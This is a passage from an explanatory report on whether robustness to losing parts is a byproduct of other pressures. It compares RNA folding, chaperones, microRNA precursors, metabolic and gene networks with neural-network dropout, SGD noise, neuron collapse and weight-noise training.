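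They call the finding preliminary, and it may have a simpler explanation. Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, so the networks may have had fewer features only because they had learned less of the task. A narrow network that is missing most of its neurons will struggle to learn anything. The experiment also counted features without deleting neurons from the trained networks, so the redundancy is inferred from the lower count.

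*Superposition and Dropout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar experiments on even smaller networks and includes a control for this problem. The networks had to squeeze a list of features through a few neurons and then reconstruct it. With two neurons and five features that were rarely active, a network without dropout stored all five by arranging them like the corners of a pentagon. A network with dropout never stored all five. At most, it stored two per neuron, one making the neuron's value positive and the other making it negative. Dropout made reconstruction worse, and extra training did not close the gap. But a network without dropout still had much more superposition when its training was stopped at the same level of performance, so poor learning cannot be the whole reason for the difference.

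In both sets of experiments, dropout usually left less superposition, but the explanations nearly contradict each other. Bereska and colleagues think that each feature spreads over more neurons. The LessWrong author suggests that dropout discourages spreading, because the more neurons a feature uses, the more likely it is that at least one of them is missing. At a dropout rate of 10%, a feature on one neuron is undisturbed 90% of the time, and a feature on five neurons only 59% of the time. The two-neuron networks stored fewer features and had no redundancy, because each feature ended up on a single neuron and deleting that neuron would erase it.

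The two-weight example suggests how both could be right. Sharing made a disturbance more likely but less harmful, and it helped overall because the second unit was otherwise unused. If that unit already carries another feature, sharing also causes interference. Spreading a feature should therefore help in a wide network with idle neurons but not in one with few to spare. This is only a guess, and the narrow networks of Bereska and colleagues don't fit it well, since they lost the most features and would have had the least room for duplicates.

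The LessWrong experiments also had an exception: dropout slightly increased superposition when features were active most of the time and differed in importance, because it encouraged weak representations of the less important features. A commenter on the post proposed that dropout might produce redundancy between components in different layers rather than within a layer, which neither set of experiments could detect. A lower feature count is poor evidence of redundancy by itself. A more direct measure compares random subsets of a layer's neurons with the whole layer, and it hardly changes with dropout.

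### Language models pretrained with and without dropout

Dropout rates in language models have fallen considerably since 2012. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used 10% and that recent open models such as LLaMA report none. Large models now usually train on each piece of text only once in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. That leaves little opportunity to overfit, the problem dropout was meant to solve.

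Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps under these conditions. They pretrained BERT with dropout rates of 0 and 10%, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, from an open family of language models, with rates of 0 and 30%. The models trained without dropout predicted held-out text better. The Pythia models trained without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The BERT models trained without dropout answered questions better after further training and were marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 15% did less harm than 30%.

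In the 2012 experiments, dropout improved accuracy on new data by more than enough to offset any capacity the network lost. In single-pass pretraining, it brought no such gain, so a developer who wanted robustness to missing units would have to accept a somewhat worse model.

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of how the BERT models stored facts by trying to edit those facts with two methods. MEND takes the gradient that would teach the model a new fact and converts it into a change in the weights of the MLP blocks. ReFT leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal vectors as it runs. They tested each edit on phrasings of the fact that they had not used to make the edit. After enough pretraining, MEND edits succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout. ReFT edits succeeded about equally often in both models.

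They hypothesize that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit can change one copy and miss the others. Dropout should reward this kind of redundancy, and the mechanism is plausible. A gradient would not reveal a copy that contributes nothing while another one works, just as single ablations do not reveal a silent backup.

But MEND would also work less well if dropout had produced one copy spread over many neurons, as in the two-weight example, or if it had produced a worse model. Liu and colleagues describe the facts as "less localized", which fits a single diffuse copy as well as several separate ones. The ReFT result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Liu and colleagues attribute it to how ReFT edits the vectors, which makes the distance between stored facts less important.

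A deletion test could distinguish independent copies from a single diffuse copy. If the copies are independent, deleting two together should do more damage than expected from deleting each alone, as in a double gene knockout. A single diffuse copy should degrade gradually as neurons are removed. Liu and colleagues deleted no components, so their study did not measure robustness to loss. But they released the pretrained models, which differ in little besides dropout, so other researchers could remove the same share of neurons or heads from each and compare the damage, after allowing for the better starting performance of the models without dropout.

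## Robustness as a byproduct in living things

Dropout directly trains a network to work with parts missing. Organisms lose genes to mutation, but heat, hunger and chemical noise disturb them far more often. They also have to grow well when nothing disturbs them. Tolerance of a broken gene could therefore be a byproduct of coping with the environment (a congruent origin) or of working well (an intrinsic origin).

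### When one mechanism covers two disturbances

On the estimates given earlier, each generation of new mutations adds 0.001 to 0.01 times a trait's environmental variance. If the environmental variance is 1, a gene that halves both kinds of variance removes 0.5 of environmental variance and at most 0.005 of the variance from one generation's mutations, so at least 99% of what it removes is environmental. This somewhat overstates the difference, because offspring inherit mutations but not the effects of a cold summer. If a typical mutation lasted 100 generations before selection removed it, the variance from mutations would build up to between a tenth of the environmental variance and an equal amount. Even then, environmental variation would contribute at least as much as mutation to selection for the gene.

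All this assumes that one mechanism buffers both genetic and non-genetic disturbances. *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character* (2021) argues that selection for one kind of robustness also produces the other if the two share a physiological basis. Otherwise, each can evolve independently. A single mechanism may not even buffer two kinds of non-genetic disturbance. De Visser and colleagues describe work in which Hsp90, a chaperone that protects fruit flies against changes in their surroundings, did not reduce developmental noise, measured as small differences between a fly's left and right sides.

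The optimum also has to stay the same when the environment changes. If a different trait value is best in the cold, selection favors a trait that changes with temperature.

Robustness to one disturbance is most likely to carry over to another when the two have nearly the same effect. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one amino acid in a protein. A misreading puts a wrong amino acid into one copy of the protein, while a mutation can put it into every copy. *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* notes that the genetic code is remarkably good at limiting the damage from misreadings. Szöllősi and Derényi (2008), in *Congruent evolution of genetic and environmental robustness in microRNA*, describe a test that compared the real code with 10,000 random ones. When a single letter changed, only two of the random codes did better at keeping the new amino acid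 similar in polarity to the old one. A code that limits the damage from misreadings also limits the damage from single-letter mutations for the same reason, but it doesn't protect a cell that has lost the whole gene.

### RNA that holds its shape

An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of letters, and it folds because some letters pair with others. Heat makes it switch between its lowest-energy fold and other folds. Ancel and Fontana (2000), in *Plasticity, Evolvability, and Modularity in RNA*, used folding as a simple model of how a genotype (the sequence) produces a trait (the shape). They simulated populations of RNA evolving toward a target shape and found that the shapes a molecule took when heat disturbed it resembled the shapes of its mutants. They called this plastogenetic congruence. Selection for molecules that stayed in the target shape despite heat also favored molecules whose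 mutants kept that shape.

A simplified example shows why. The time a molecule spends in a fold of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature, k is a constant and kT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at body temperature. Suppose two molecules each have a best fold and one alternative. In the first molecule, the alternative's energy is 3 kilocalories per mole higher, so the molecule spends 99% of its time in the best fold. In the second, the difference is 0.1 kilocalories per mole, and the molecule spends only 54% of its time in the best fold.

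If a mutation weakens the best fold by 1 kilocalorie in both molecules, the first still spends 96% of its time in that fold, but the second spends only 19%. The energy margin that protects the first molecule from heat also protects it from the mutation.

*Describing the structural robustness landscape of bacterial small RNAs* reports the same link in simulations of one bacterial RNA's evolution that accepted only mutations that preserved its structure. Robustness to mutation and robustness to the environment rose and fell together, although some individual mutations moved them in opposite directions.

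### Chaperones

When researchers disrupted Hsp90 in fruit flies and in the plant *Arabidopsis*, genetic differences that had shown no effect began to change the organisms' traits, so normal Hsp90 must have been hiding them. Biologists think chaperones like Hsp90 evolved to protect organisms from heat and other non-genetic disturbances, so hiding mutations would be a side effect.

Mario Fares and colleagues (2002) studied mutations that had accumulated in *E. coli* in the laboratory, which avoids relying on old hidden variants, a biased sample. After 3,240 generations of accumulating mutations, the bacteria had lost fitness. Making them overproduce the chaperone GroEL restored it, but only in a rich medium, plausibly because making so much extra protein is too great a burden for a poorly fed cell. The experiment shows that extra GroEL can compensate for mutations, but not how much the normal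 amount does.

De Visser and colleagues point out, however, that heat-shock proteins often have vital functions in unstressed cells too. If ordinary protein folding is enough to explain why a cell has a chaperone, then the chaperone's buffering of mutations is intrinsic, and selection for heat tolerance isn't needed to explain it. Testing between the two explanations would require comparing lineages that evolved with and without heat stress.

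Under either explanation, a chaperone can't stand in for an enzyme whose gene is gone.

### The microRNA dispute

MicroRNAs are short RNAs, about 22 letters long, that regulate other genes. The cell cuts each one out of a longer precursor, which must fold into a hairpin for the cutting enzyme, Dicer, to process it properly. Selection therefore preserves the hairpin, but biologists have disagreed about whether selection has also made the hairpin robust.

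Elhanan Borenstein and Eytan Ruppin (2006) compared natural precursors with random sequences that had the same lowest-energy fold. For each sequence of length L, they predicted the fold of all 3L single-letter mutants. If the fold of mutant *i* differs from the original by *d*ᵢ base pairs, the robustness of the sequence is

η = the average of (1 − *d*ᵢ/L) over all the mutants.

Natural precursors scored higher than the random sequences. They also folded more stably, but the two advantages were only weakly correlated. Borenstein and Ruppin concluded that selection had favored robustness to mutation directly.

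Szöllősi and Derényi doubted this because of the population sizes it would require. Simulations of RNA evolution suggest that direct selection needs N_e *u* above 1, where N_e is the effective population size and *u* is the mutation rate per letter. In humans, N_e *u* is about 0.00025, which is too low by a factor of 4,000. In fruit flies, it is still too low by a factor of more than 200.

Szöllősi and Derényi traced part of the result to the random sequences. Borenstein and Ruppin had generated these with a program that changes letters in a random sequence until the molecule has the right fold. Because the program stops there, its sequences tend to lie just inside the set of working sequences, where many mutations destroy the fold. Natural precursors have had millions of years to drift away from that edge. To make the comparison fairer, they let each random sequence drift too, by trying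 many random substitutions and keeping those that preserved the fold.

They compared each of 3,641 precursors with more than 800 such sequences and called a precursor significantly robust if it was more robust than at least 95% of its comparison group. By chance, 5% should pass. When they counted only the mutants with exactly the original fold, 8% of precursors passed, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared. With Borenstein and Ruppin's distance-based measure, 17% still passed. Mutations changed the fold of natural precursors about as often as that of the random sequences, but the changed folds stayed closer to the original.

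The other change was to the measure of heat robustness. Borenstein and Ruppin had used the energy of the best fold, but a molecule with a very stable best fold can still spend half its time in another that is nearly as stable. Szöllősi and Derényi instead calculated how much of its time a molecule spends within a given distance of its best fold. With the limit at 25 base pairs, 28% of precursors were significantly robust to heat, and the correlation between robustness to heat and robustness to mutation was 0.73, compared with 0.22 under the old energy measure.

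They concluded that the precursors' robustness to mutation was a byproduct of selection for robustness to heat. Heat affects the molecule itself and not just its mutants, so selection for heat robustness doesn't need a high N_e *u*. Shu, Bo and colleagues (2007) had already suggested a congruent origin in *In silico genetic robustness analysis of microRNA secondary structures*, after examining 1,082 microRNA genes in six species. However, the correlation they found was only moderately higher than Borenstein and Ruppin's.

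A correlation can't show which kind of selection came first, so the case for congruence depends heavily on the population-size argument. Szöllősi and Derényi also reported that the precursors' advantage was larger for heat than for mutation. More precursors were significantly robust to heat than to mutation, but the precursors' average rank was slightly better for mutation (0.29, compared with 0.31 for heat, where 0 is the most robust and 0.5 is ordinary).

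### Was there any extra robustness to explain?

In *MicroRNA Precursors Are Not Structurally Robust but Plastic* (2012), Rodrigo and Elena argued that even the corrected random sequences had not drifted far enough. Most letters in a hairpin are paired, and changing one letter of a pair usually breaks the pair, so a sequence that can change only one letter at a time does not easily move away from the edge. They also allowed both letters of a pair to change at once.

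With these comparison sequences, the extra robustness disappeared. Only 2% of 450 human precursors and none of 100 from the worm *C. elegans* were significantly robust to mutation, fewer than chance would produce. About 13% of the human precursors were significantly fragile. Many precursors also switched among more folds than expected. Rodrigo and Elena suggest that selection favored this flexibility, perhaps because it lets one precursor yield several microRNAs. They acknowledge that a predicted fold is a crude stand-in for fitness, because a precursor with an altered fold may still work.

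Their results also depend on the software. In *RNAdualPF*, Garcia-Martin, Bayegan and colleagues (2016) used a new program to generate comparison sequences for 250 *C. elegans* precursors. When they put no limit on G and C, these made up 82% of the comparison sequences but only 43% of the natural ones. The natural precursors then appeared more robust than the comparison average, by 0.6 standard deviations. When the proportion of G and C matched, they appeared less robust than average, by 1.3 standard deviations.

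The second comparison may be unfair in the other direction. The program favors sequences with low energy in the target fold, and even with G and C matched, its sequences were more stable than the natural ones (−0.48 against −0.38 per letter). If stable RNAs also withstand mutation better, as the folding example suggests, the natural precursors were compared with unusually robust sequences. Garcia-Martin and colleagues warn that such conclusions may depend heavily on the software.

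The link between the two kinds of robustness has held up better than the claim that microRNAs have an unusual amount of either. Rodrigo and Elena still found the link in three of the four organisms they studied. RNA physics can therefore produce congruence, but it is doubtful that selection for heat tolerance did so in microRNA precursors. Rodrigo and Elena cite Price and colleagues (2011), who studied how fruit fly precursors changed over millions of years. The precursors' robustness to mutation had, if anything, fallen slightly, and Price and colleagues concluded that selection had acted on function and not on either kind of robustness. Any robustness these precursors have would then be intrinsic, in this report's terms.

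### Noise tolerance that doesn't carry over

Cells also have to cope with internal noise. A cell makes protein from temporary RNA copies of a gene, called transcripts, and often has so few of them that their number varies noticeably by chance. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, expect a system that withstands noise and environmental change to withstand some mutations too. Which mutations it withstands depends on how it handles the noise.

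Draghi and Whitlock (2015), in *Robustness to noise in gene expression evolves despite epistatic constraints*, modeled a trait as φ × *n*, where *n* is the number of transcripts and φ is the effect of each. If *n* varies randomly around an average of Y, the trait has mean φY and standard deviation φ√Y, so the noise relative to the mean is 1/√Y. With 100 transcripts, the noise is 10% of the mean. With 400 transcripts that each have a quarter of the effect, the mean is the same but the noise is 5%. In their simulations, genes evolved toward more transcripts with weaker effects, mainly through small beneficial mutations.

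Now suppose a mutation disables one of an organism's two copies of the gene. By the same formula, 400 transcripts become 200 and the trait drops by half. The trait would also drop by half if the gene had started with 100 transcripts, so this way of averaging out noise gives no protection against losing a copy.

Feedback could protect against both noise and the loss of a gene copy. If a gene's product slows its own production, losing one copy causes the other to produce more. Feedback also evolved in the simulations, where it reduced noise further. Establishing a congruent origin for tolerance of loss therefore requires knowing the mechanism, as well as evidence that selection favored tolerance of noise.

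### Changing diets

A changing food supply is a more promising explanation for robustness to losing whole genes, because an organism that lives on several foods needs several sets of enzymes. Soyer and Pfeiffer (2010), in *Evolution under Fluctuating Environments Explains Observed Robustness in Metabolic Networks*, simulated the evolution of metabolic networks in stable and changing environments. Networks that evolved in changing environments tolerated single gene deletions better than those from stable ones when tested in a single environment. They also had more enzymes with several functions and more reaction rates that could vary independently.

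But Soyer and Pfeiffer call this robustness "apparent", because it dropped significantly when they tested each deletion in all the environments that the network had experienced. A network can look robust without having any backups. Suppose it has 10 enzymes for food A only, 10 for food B only and 10 for both. On food A, a third of the deletions do no harm, but every deletion does harm on at least one of the two foods. A network that had evolved on food A alone would have only 20 enzymes and need all of them, so it would look less robust, although neither network has backups. Yeast growing on glucose also looked misleadingly robust.

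Robustness fell in the simulations but did not necessarily vanish, so enzymes with several functions may have given some real protection. Freilich, Kreimer and colleagues (2010), in *Decoupling Environment-Dependent and Independent Genetic Robustness across Bacterial Species*, argued that separating the effects of diet from other origins of robustness requires comparing many species under diverse conditions. Simulations support the congruent explanation for metabolism, but the 489 models of real organisms in *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* do not. Ho and Zhang's rival adaptive explanation also depends on models.

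### Halving an enzyme and removing it

Kacser and Burns (1981) worked out Wright's intrinsic explanation of dominance for a chain of enzymes in which each one processes what the previous one has made. The flux, J, is the rate at which material passes through the whole chain. If each enzyme's rate rises in proportion to the material available to it, the chain behaves like electrical resistors in a row:

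J = k / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ),

where eᵢ is the activity of enzyme *i* and k depends on the concentrations at the two ends of the chain. With ten enzymes of activity 1, the sum in the denominator is 10. Halving the activity of one enzyme raises its term from 1 to 2 and the sum to 11, so the flux falls to 10/11 of its old value, a loss of about 9%.

The loss is small because material piles up in front of the weakened enzyme and makes it work faster. Half as many enzyme molecules carry 91% of the old flux, so each one handles about 1.8 times as much as before. But the effect has a limit:

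| Activity left in one of ten enzymes | Sum in the denominator | Flux left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 50% | 11 | 91% |
| 10% | 19 | 53% |
| 1% | 109 | 9% |
| 0% | infinite | 0% |

An individual with one broken copy of a gene is in the second row, which is why Kacser and Burns could explain dominance. A knockout is in the last row, where no enzyme is left to process the material, however fast it piles up. The leveling-off that lets an organism tolerate losing half of an enzyme therefore can't explain how it tolerates losing all of it.

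### Is dominance inevitable?

Kacser and Burns measured an enzyme's influence by its control coefficient, the percentage change in flux when the enzyme's activity changes by 1%. The coefficients in a chain of enzymes add up to 1, so the average in a chain of ten is 0.1. Changing the activity of any one enzyme should therefore have little effect on flux, which is why they thought dominance was inevitable. Porteous's *A rational treatment of Mendelian genetics* also bases a general account of dominant and recessive traits on how flux responds to changes in enzyme activity.

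Individual enzymes can have coefficients far from the average of 0.1. If one slow enzyme contributes 9 of the 10 units in the denominator and the other nine together contribute 1, the slow enzyme's coefficient is 0.9, and halving its activity cuts the flux by 47%. Dominance would be weak for this enzyme's gene and very strong for the other nine genes.

Another objection comes from *Nonlinear Enzyme Kinetics Can Lead to High Metabolic Flux Control Coefficients* (1996), which argues that a single enzyme can strongly control the flux through a chain of reactions once its rate is no longer proportional to the available material. For example, an enzyme already working at its maximum rate can't speed up when material builds up in front of it. If that enzyme limits the chain and the cell makes half as much of it, the flux falls by nearly half.

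The coefficients also describe only very small changes, so they are a poor guide to knockouts. If a coefficient of 0.1 held for large changes, halving an enzyme would reduce the flux by 5% and removing it would reduce the flux by 10%. In the ten-enzyme chain, the true reductions are 9% and 100%.

De Visser and colleagues list critics, from 1987 onward, of the claim that this tolerance is inevitable. The recessive mutations that Huber and colleagues found in structural proteins are also hard to explain by enzyme chains. The calculation still shows that a pathway can easily be tolerant of losing half of an enzyme's activity without any selection for tolerance. But if the amount of tolerance depends on how control is shared among the enzymes, selection could in principle change it.

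### Surviving a complete loss

To survive the complete loss of an enzyme, a cell needs another way to do the job. A duplicate gene is one possibility, but many dispensable genes have none. De Visser and colleagues report that at least 40% of the yeast genes with very mild knockout effects exist in a single copy. Knocking out one gene of a duplicate pair was 20% more likely to have a weak effect than knocking out a single-copy gene, so duplicates help but are not the whole explanation. (Some of the single-copy genes may simply have been idle.)

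In *Degeneracy*, Whitacre emphasizes parts that share some functions but not others. His examples include two pathways that break down glucose, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway. Each can substitute for the other if necessary, though their overall effects differ. The pentose phosphate pathway also makes material for DNA, so it would be useful to a cell even if glycolysis never failed. Its ability to replace glycolysis could then be a byproduct.

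Even a poor substitute can preserve much of a pathway's function. Suppose one enzyme in the chain of ten has a side route with a tenth of its activity. If that enzyme is lost, the chain keeps 52% of its flux, compared with 95% if the enzyme had a full duplicate. The side route prevents a complete loss of activity at that step, and the leveling-off of flux limits the effect of the remaining shortfall. An experimenter who saw the cell survive might infer that it had a dedicated backup, when a minor side reaction and ordinary chemistry were enough.

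Whether a cell can survive without a reaction also depends on which other reactions it has. *Evolutionary Plasticity and Innovations in Complex Metabolic Reaction Networks* found that two random networks that can live on the same foods usually share few essential reactions. Evolution can therefore make a reaction dispensable by adding another one for an unrelated reason.

Some genes are dispensable even though no other gene substitutes for them. Félix and Wagner discuss the vulva of *C. elegans*, the organ through which the worm lays its eggs. Six cells can form it, and a signal from a neighboring cell normally makes three of them do so. The number seems to stay at three over a wide range of signal strengths. A worm with one broken copy of the signal gene develops normally, as does a worm missing only GAP-1 or only SLI-1, two proteins that restrain the response to the signal. A worm missing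 both proteins grows too much vulval tissue.

The double knockout does more harm than the two single ones combined, but this could happen even if neither protein is the other's backup. Suppose that development is normal for any signal between 50 and 150, that the usual level is 100, and that losing either protein adds 30. Losing one gives 130, which is harmless, and losing both gives 160, which is harmful. Neither protein has to do more when the other is missing. The extra harm can come from an output that stays the same over a range of signals, so showing that there is a backup also requires observing that a part changes its contribution when the other is lost.

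### Gene networks that settle down

Genes switch one another on and off, and in a developing embryo these interactions have to settle into a stable pattern. Mark Siegal and Aviv Bergman (2002) simulated such networks and argued that selection for reaching a stable pattern from the starting point may be the main cause of their robustness to mutation. De Visser and colleagues classify this robustness as intrinsic because the model contains no noise or environmental change.

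A gene with five regulators illustrates how the two properties could be connected. Each regulator pushes the gene on (+1) or off (−1), and the gene is active if the total is above zero. If all five push it on, the total is 5. If one of them started in the wrong state and pushed the other way, the total would still be 3, so the gene would be active and could help bring the rest of the network to its usual pattern. If a mutation removed one regulator instead, the total would be 4. But if three regulators push the gene on and two push it off, the total is only 1. One regulator in the wrong state can lower it to −1, and removing one can lower it to 0, so either change can leave the gene inactive. Agreement among the regulators therefore helps the network settle and also lets it tolerate a missing part.

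Whether this is true of gene networks in general is unknown. De Visser and colleagues call for studies of a wider range of network designs.

George von Dassow and colleagues (2000) modeled a real network that helps divide a fruit fly embryo into segments. They had not selected for robustness, but the simplest versions of the model that worked were robust. De Visser and colleagues describe this robustness as an unexpected byproduct.

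### Wide and narrow plateaus

We can place these simulations on the map introduced earlier, where working versions of a network form a plateau and a mutation is one step. If the map is a grid where each square has four neighbors, we can compare two plateaus of 100 squares, a 10-by-10 block and a corridor one square wide.

In the block, the 64 inner squares have four working neighbors, the 32 edge squares have three and the four corners have two. The average square has 3.6 working neighbors out of 4, so a random mutation is harmless 90% of the time. In the corridor, the average is 1.98 out of 4, so a random mutation is harmless about 50% of the time. Both plateaus contain the same number of working networks, but a population that lands anywhere on the block is likely to be robust immediately, so its robustness is intrinsic.

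With 900 squares of corridor attached to the block, a population that enters the plateau at random will land in the corridor nine times out of ten, where its robustness will be about 50%. If its descendants are later found in the block, selection for robustness may have moved them there.

Heat could have the same result, in which case the robustness has a congruent origin. Suppose that in hot years every square on the edge of the plateau stops working. The corridor disappears, and only the inner 64 squares of the block survive. In a normal year, every network on those squares can take a mutation in any direction and still work. A population that has lived through hot years is therefore fully robust to single mutations, even if mutations were too rare for selection to favor robustness to them.

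To find out which case applies to a real network, one has to estimate the width of its plateau. A plateau can be wide in every direction and still occupy a tiny part of the map, so the share of random settings that work can be a misleading measure of width. Suppose a model has 50 adjustable parameters and works for only one in 200 random settings. If the parameters act independently, each must be acceptable over about 90% of its range, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. If each were acceptable over only half its range, a random setting would work about once in 10¹⁵ tries.

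A network that is robust today may not have been robust when its function first evolved. De Visser and colleagues mention unpublished work by von Dassow suggesting that the fly's network could have had simpler, less robust predecessors. If it did, the modern network's robustness might result from later selection rather than from the function itself.

Timing would help distinguish intrinsic from adaptive robustness. According to de Visser and colleagues, intrinsic robustness is a byproduct of a trait's improvement, so it should increase while the trait is still getting better, whereas adaptive robustness should build up mostly afterward.

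## Noise and shared neurons as causes of redundancy in networks

In RNA, tolerance of heat carries over to mutations because both disturb the fold similarly. Even when nobody removes parts during training, neural networks face noisy updates, possible errors in their inputs, and interference between features that share neurons. If coping with one of these disturbances also helps a network tolerate the loss of a neuron or an attention head, that tolerance has a congruent origin. As in RNA, this should depend on how similarly the disturbance and the loss affect the system.

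### Why noisy updates favor flat regions

The noise comes from using a random batch of data at each step, a method known as stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. To see where it leads, picture the loss as a landscape with many valleys that are equally deep. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so a small change in the weights matters only through the curvature. If *h*ᵢ is the curvature along weight *i*, and random noise with variance σ² disturbs every weight, the loss rises on average by

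(σ²/2)(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ).

The sum in brackets is a common measure of sharpness. In a flat valley the sum is small, and small random changes to the weights do little harm.

SGD leaves sharp valleys more easily than flat ones because its noise is stronger along steeper directions, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains. In the simulations in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training repeatedly escaped from sharp valleys before it settled in a valley. When the noise was stronger, training settled later and was more likely to end in a flat valley. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that SGD is biased toward flat valleys under certain assumptions about the noise and the shape of the loss.

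Gradient descent on the whole training set has no such noise, and it tends to move into sharper regions until the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature, reaches 2/η, where η is the step size. In a direction with curvature *h*, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*h*, so when *h* exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. With noise, training usually settles at a lower sharpness.

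SGD does not always tend toward flat solutions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved a simplified network exactly and found that SGD tends toward solutions whose gradients vary little from batch to batch. These are the flattest solutions only if the errors in the training labels are equally large for every output. A weight leading to an output with larger label errors adds more to the variation than one leading to an output with smaller errors, although both add the same amount to sharpness. With uneven errors, SGD can therefore settle on a sharp solution when a much flatter one exists. They saw the same pattern in several kinds of network, including transformers. Computing each gradient on the whole training set stopped the drift toward sharpness, which is good evidence that the variation between batches caused it.

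### From a small change to a missing part

Flatness measures how well a network tolerates small changes to its weights, such as noise, so a flatter network may be no better at tolerating the removal of a component, which is a large change. For example, take a network with two weights in a row, *a* and *b*, whose output *abx* should equal *x*. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly, but for *x* = 1 their sharpness, *a*² + *b*², is 2 and about 100 respectively. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output by 10% in the flat network and doubles it in the sharp one. Deleting either weight reduces the output to zero in both networks.

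The effect of changing many weights depends on whether the changes cancel, as well as on their size. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each equal to 1 with a weight of 0.1, for a total of 10. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes a typical weight by about as much as deleting it would, but the changes partly cancel, so the total usually moves by about 1. Deleting all 100 weights moves the total by 10, because every change has the same sign.

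Two studies of small networks that do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, fit this distinction. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports multiplying each weight in a cluster of neurons by its own random factor. The loss stayed stable even when the factors typically differed from 1 by about a quarter. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) scaled all the weights of some small transformers by the same factor, and a change of only 5% destroyed their performance. The networks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

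The transformers also show that a spread-out solution need not be robust. They were trained without dropout, but their updates were noisy because each used a batch of 512 from about 4,700 examples. Their solutions were spread across the weights, yet removing the smallest weights ruined them.

Experiments have shown that update noise affects sharpness, but the link between sharpness and surviving the loss of a component is inferred by analogy. One could test this by training networks with different batch sizes until they performed equally well, then deleting the same share of units from each.

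### Noise that merges neurons

Update noise may also produce duplicate neurons without any preference for flatness. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so SGD can't separate them. A hidden layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs that could merge this way.

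If two neurons are nearly identical, the noise in the difference between them is roughly proportional to that difference. Such noise tends to shrink the difference. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to grow by half or shrink by half at each step. Its average stays the same, but one step up and one step down multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so it almost always shrinks toward zero.

The slope of the loss may push the neurons apart at the same time. In one dimension, the noise wins if

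L″ + D″/2 > 0,

where L″ is the curvature of the loss at the point where the neurons are identical and D″ measures how quickly the noise grows away from that point. L″ is negative if separating the neurons would lower the loss. With enough noise they can merge anyway. The noise grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size, so an engineer can adjust it.

The same process can shrink all of a neuron's weights to zero. Chen and colleagues report signs of both vanished and identical neurons in trained deep networks. Deleting a vanished neuron does no harm because the neuron did nothing, just as deleting a yeast gene for digesting a sugar does no harm when that sugar is absent. Deleting one of two identical neurons removes half of the pair's contribution, and the remaining neuron isn't a backup, as with the two equal weights under dropout.

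A collapsed network could therefore do well when a researcher deletes neurons one at a time, partly because fewer of its neurons do anything. Where real duplicates form, their origin is closer to intrinsic than congruent, because the noise produces them whether or not they help the network cope with noise.

### Adding noise to the weights on purpose

In the early 1990s, Murray and Edwards ran the most direct experiment on noise and missing parts, reported in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*. They trained small networks on two tasks, recognizing letters and telling eyes from other parts of a face. During training they randomly changed every weight by up to 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40% of its size, reducing the noise as training converged. They trained 35 networks per task at each noise level, then removed up to a quarter of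 the connections at random. The networks trained with noise lost accuracy more slowly. They also did better on new faces, with 75% correct at the highest noise level and 68% without noise.

The mathematics explains why this noise carries over to missing connections. If *T* is a weight and *o* is the output, the noise adds a penalty proportional to the sum, over all weights, of

(*T* × ∂*o*/∂*T*)².

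The derivative ∂*o*/∂*T* is how much the output changes per unit of change in the weight. Deleting the weight changes it by its full size, *T*, so the expression in brackets also roughly estimates the damage from deleting it. Noise proportional to the weights therefore penalizes a network for depending heavily on any single connection.

For the two weights that must sum to 1, noise of up to 40% adds a penalty of 0.053 × (*w*₁² + *w*₂²). A dropout rate of 5% adds almost the same penalty. In this simple case, adding weight noise during training therefore favors nearly the same solutions as removing units.

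The equivalence no longer holds when a neuron has many outgoing connections, because dropout removes them all together while weight noise disturbs each one independently. Murray and Edwards similarly distinguish noise on an input, which affects all of that input's connections at once, from noise on the weights. Their experiment is causal evidence that weight noise protects against scattered missing connections. It is still unclear whether weight noise protects equally well against the loss of a whole neuron, and the example of the neuron with 100 inputs suggests that it might not.

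After ordinary training, some neurons can matter far more than others. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), removing the tenth of neurons with the largest weights reduced two image classifiers to chance accuracy, and 20 more passes through the training data did not restore it. Retraining did restore accuracy when the researchers removed other groups of neurons. Training the same classifiers with weight noise would show whether noise makes them rely more evenly on their neurons.

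Stronger noise is also harder to train with. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) tested sharpness-aware minimization, a method that trains a network against small, harmful changes to its weights. The method could find solutions that tolerated noise, but it worked poorly with large disturbances because the gradients became too weak. Varying the size of the disturbance during training helped.

### Evolution strategies

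Evolution strategies train a network by making many randomly disturbed copies, scoring each one and moving the weights toward the copies that did relatively well. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that this improves the average score of the disturbed copies,

J(θ) = average of f(θ + σε),

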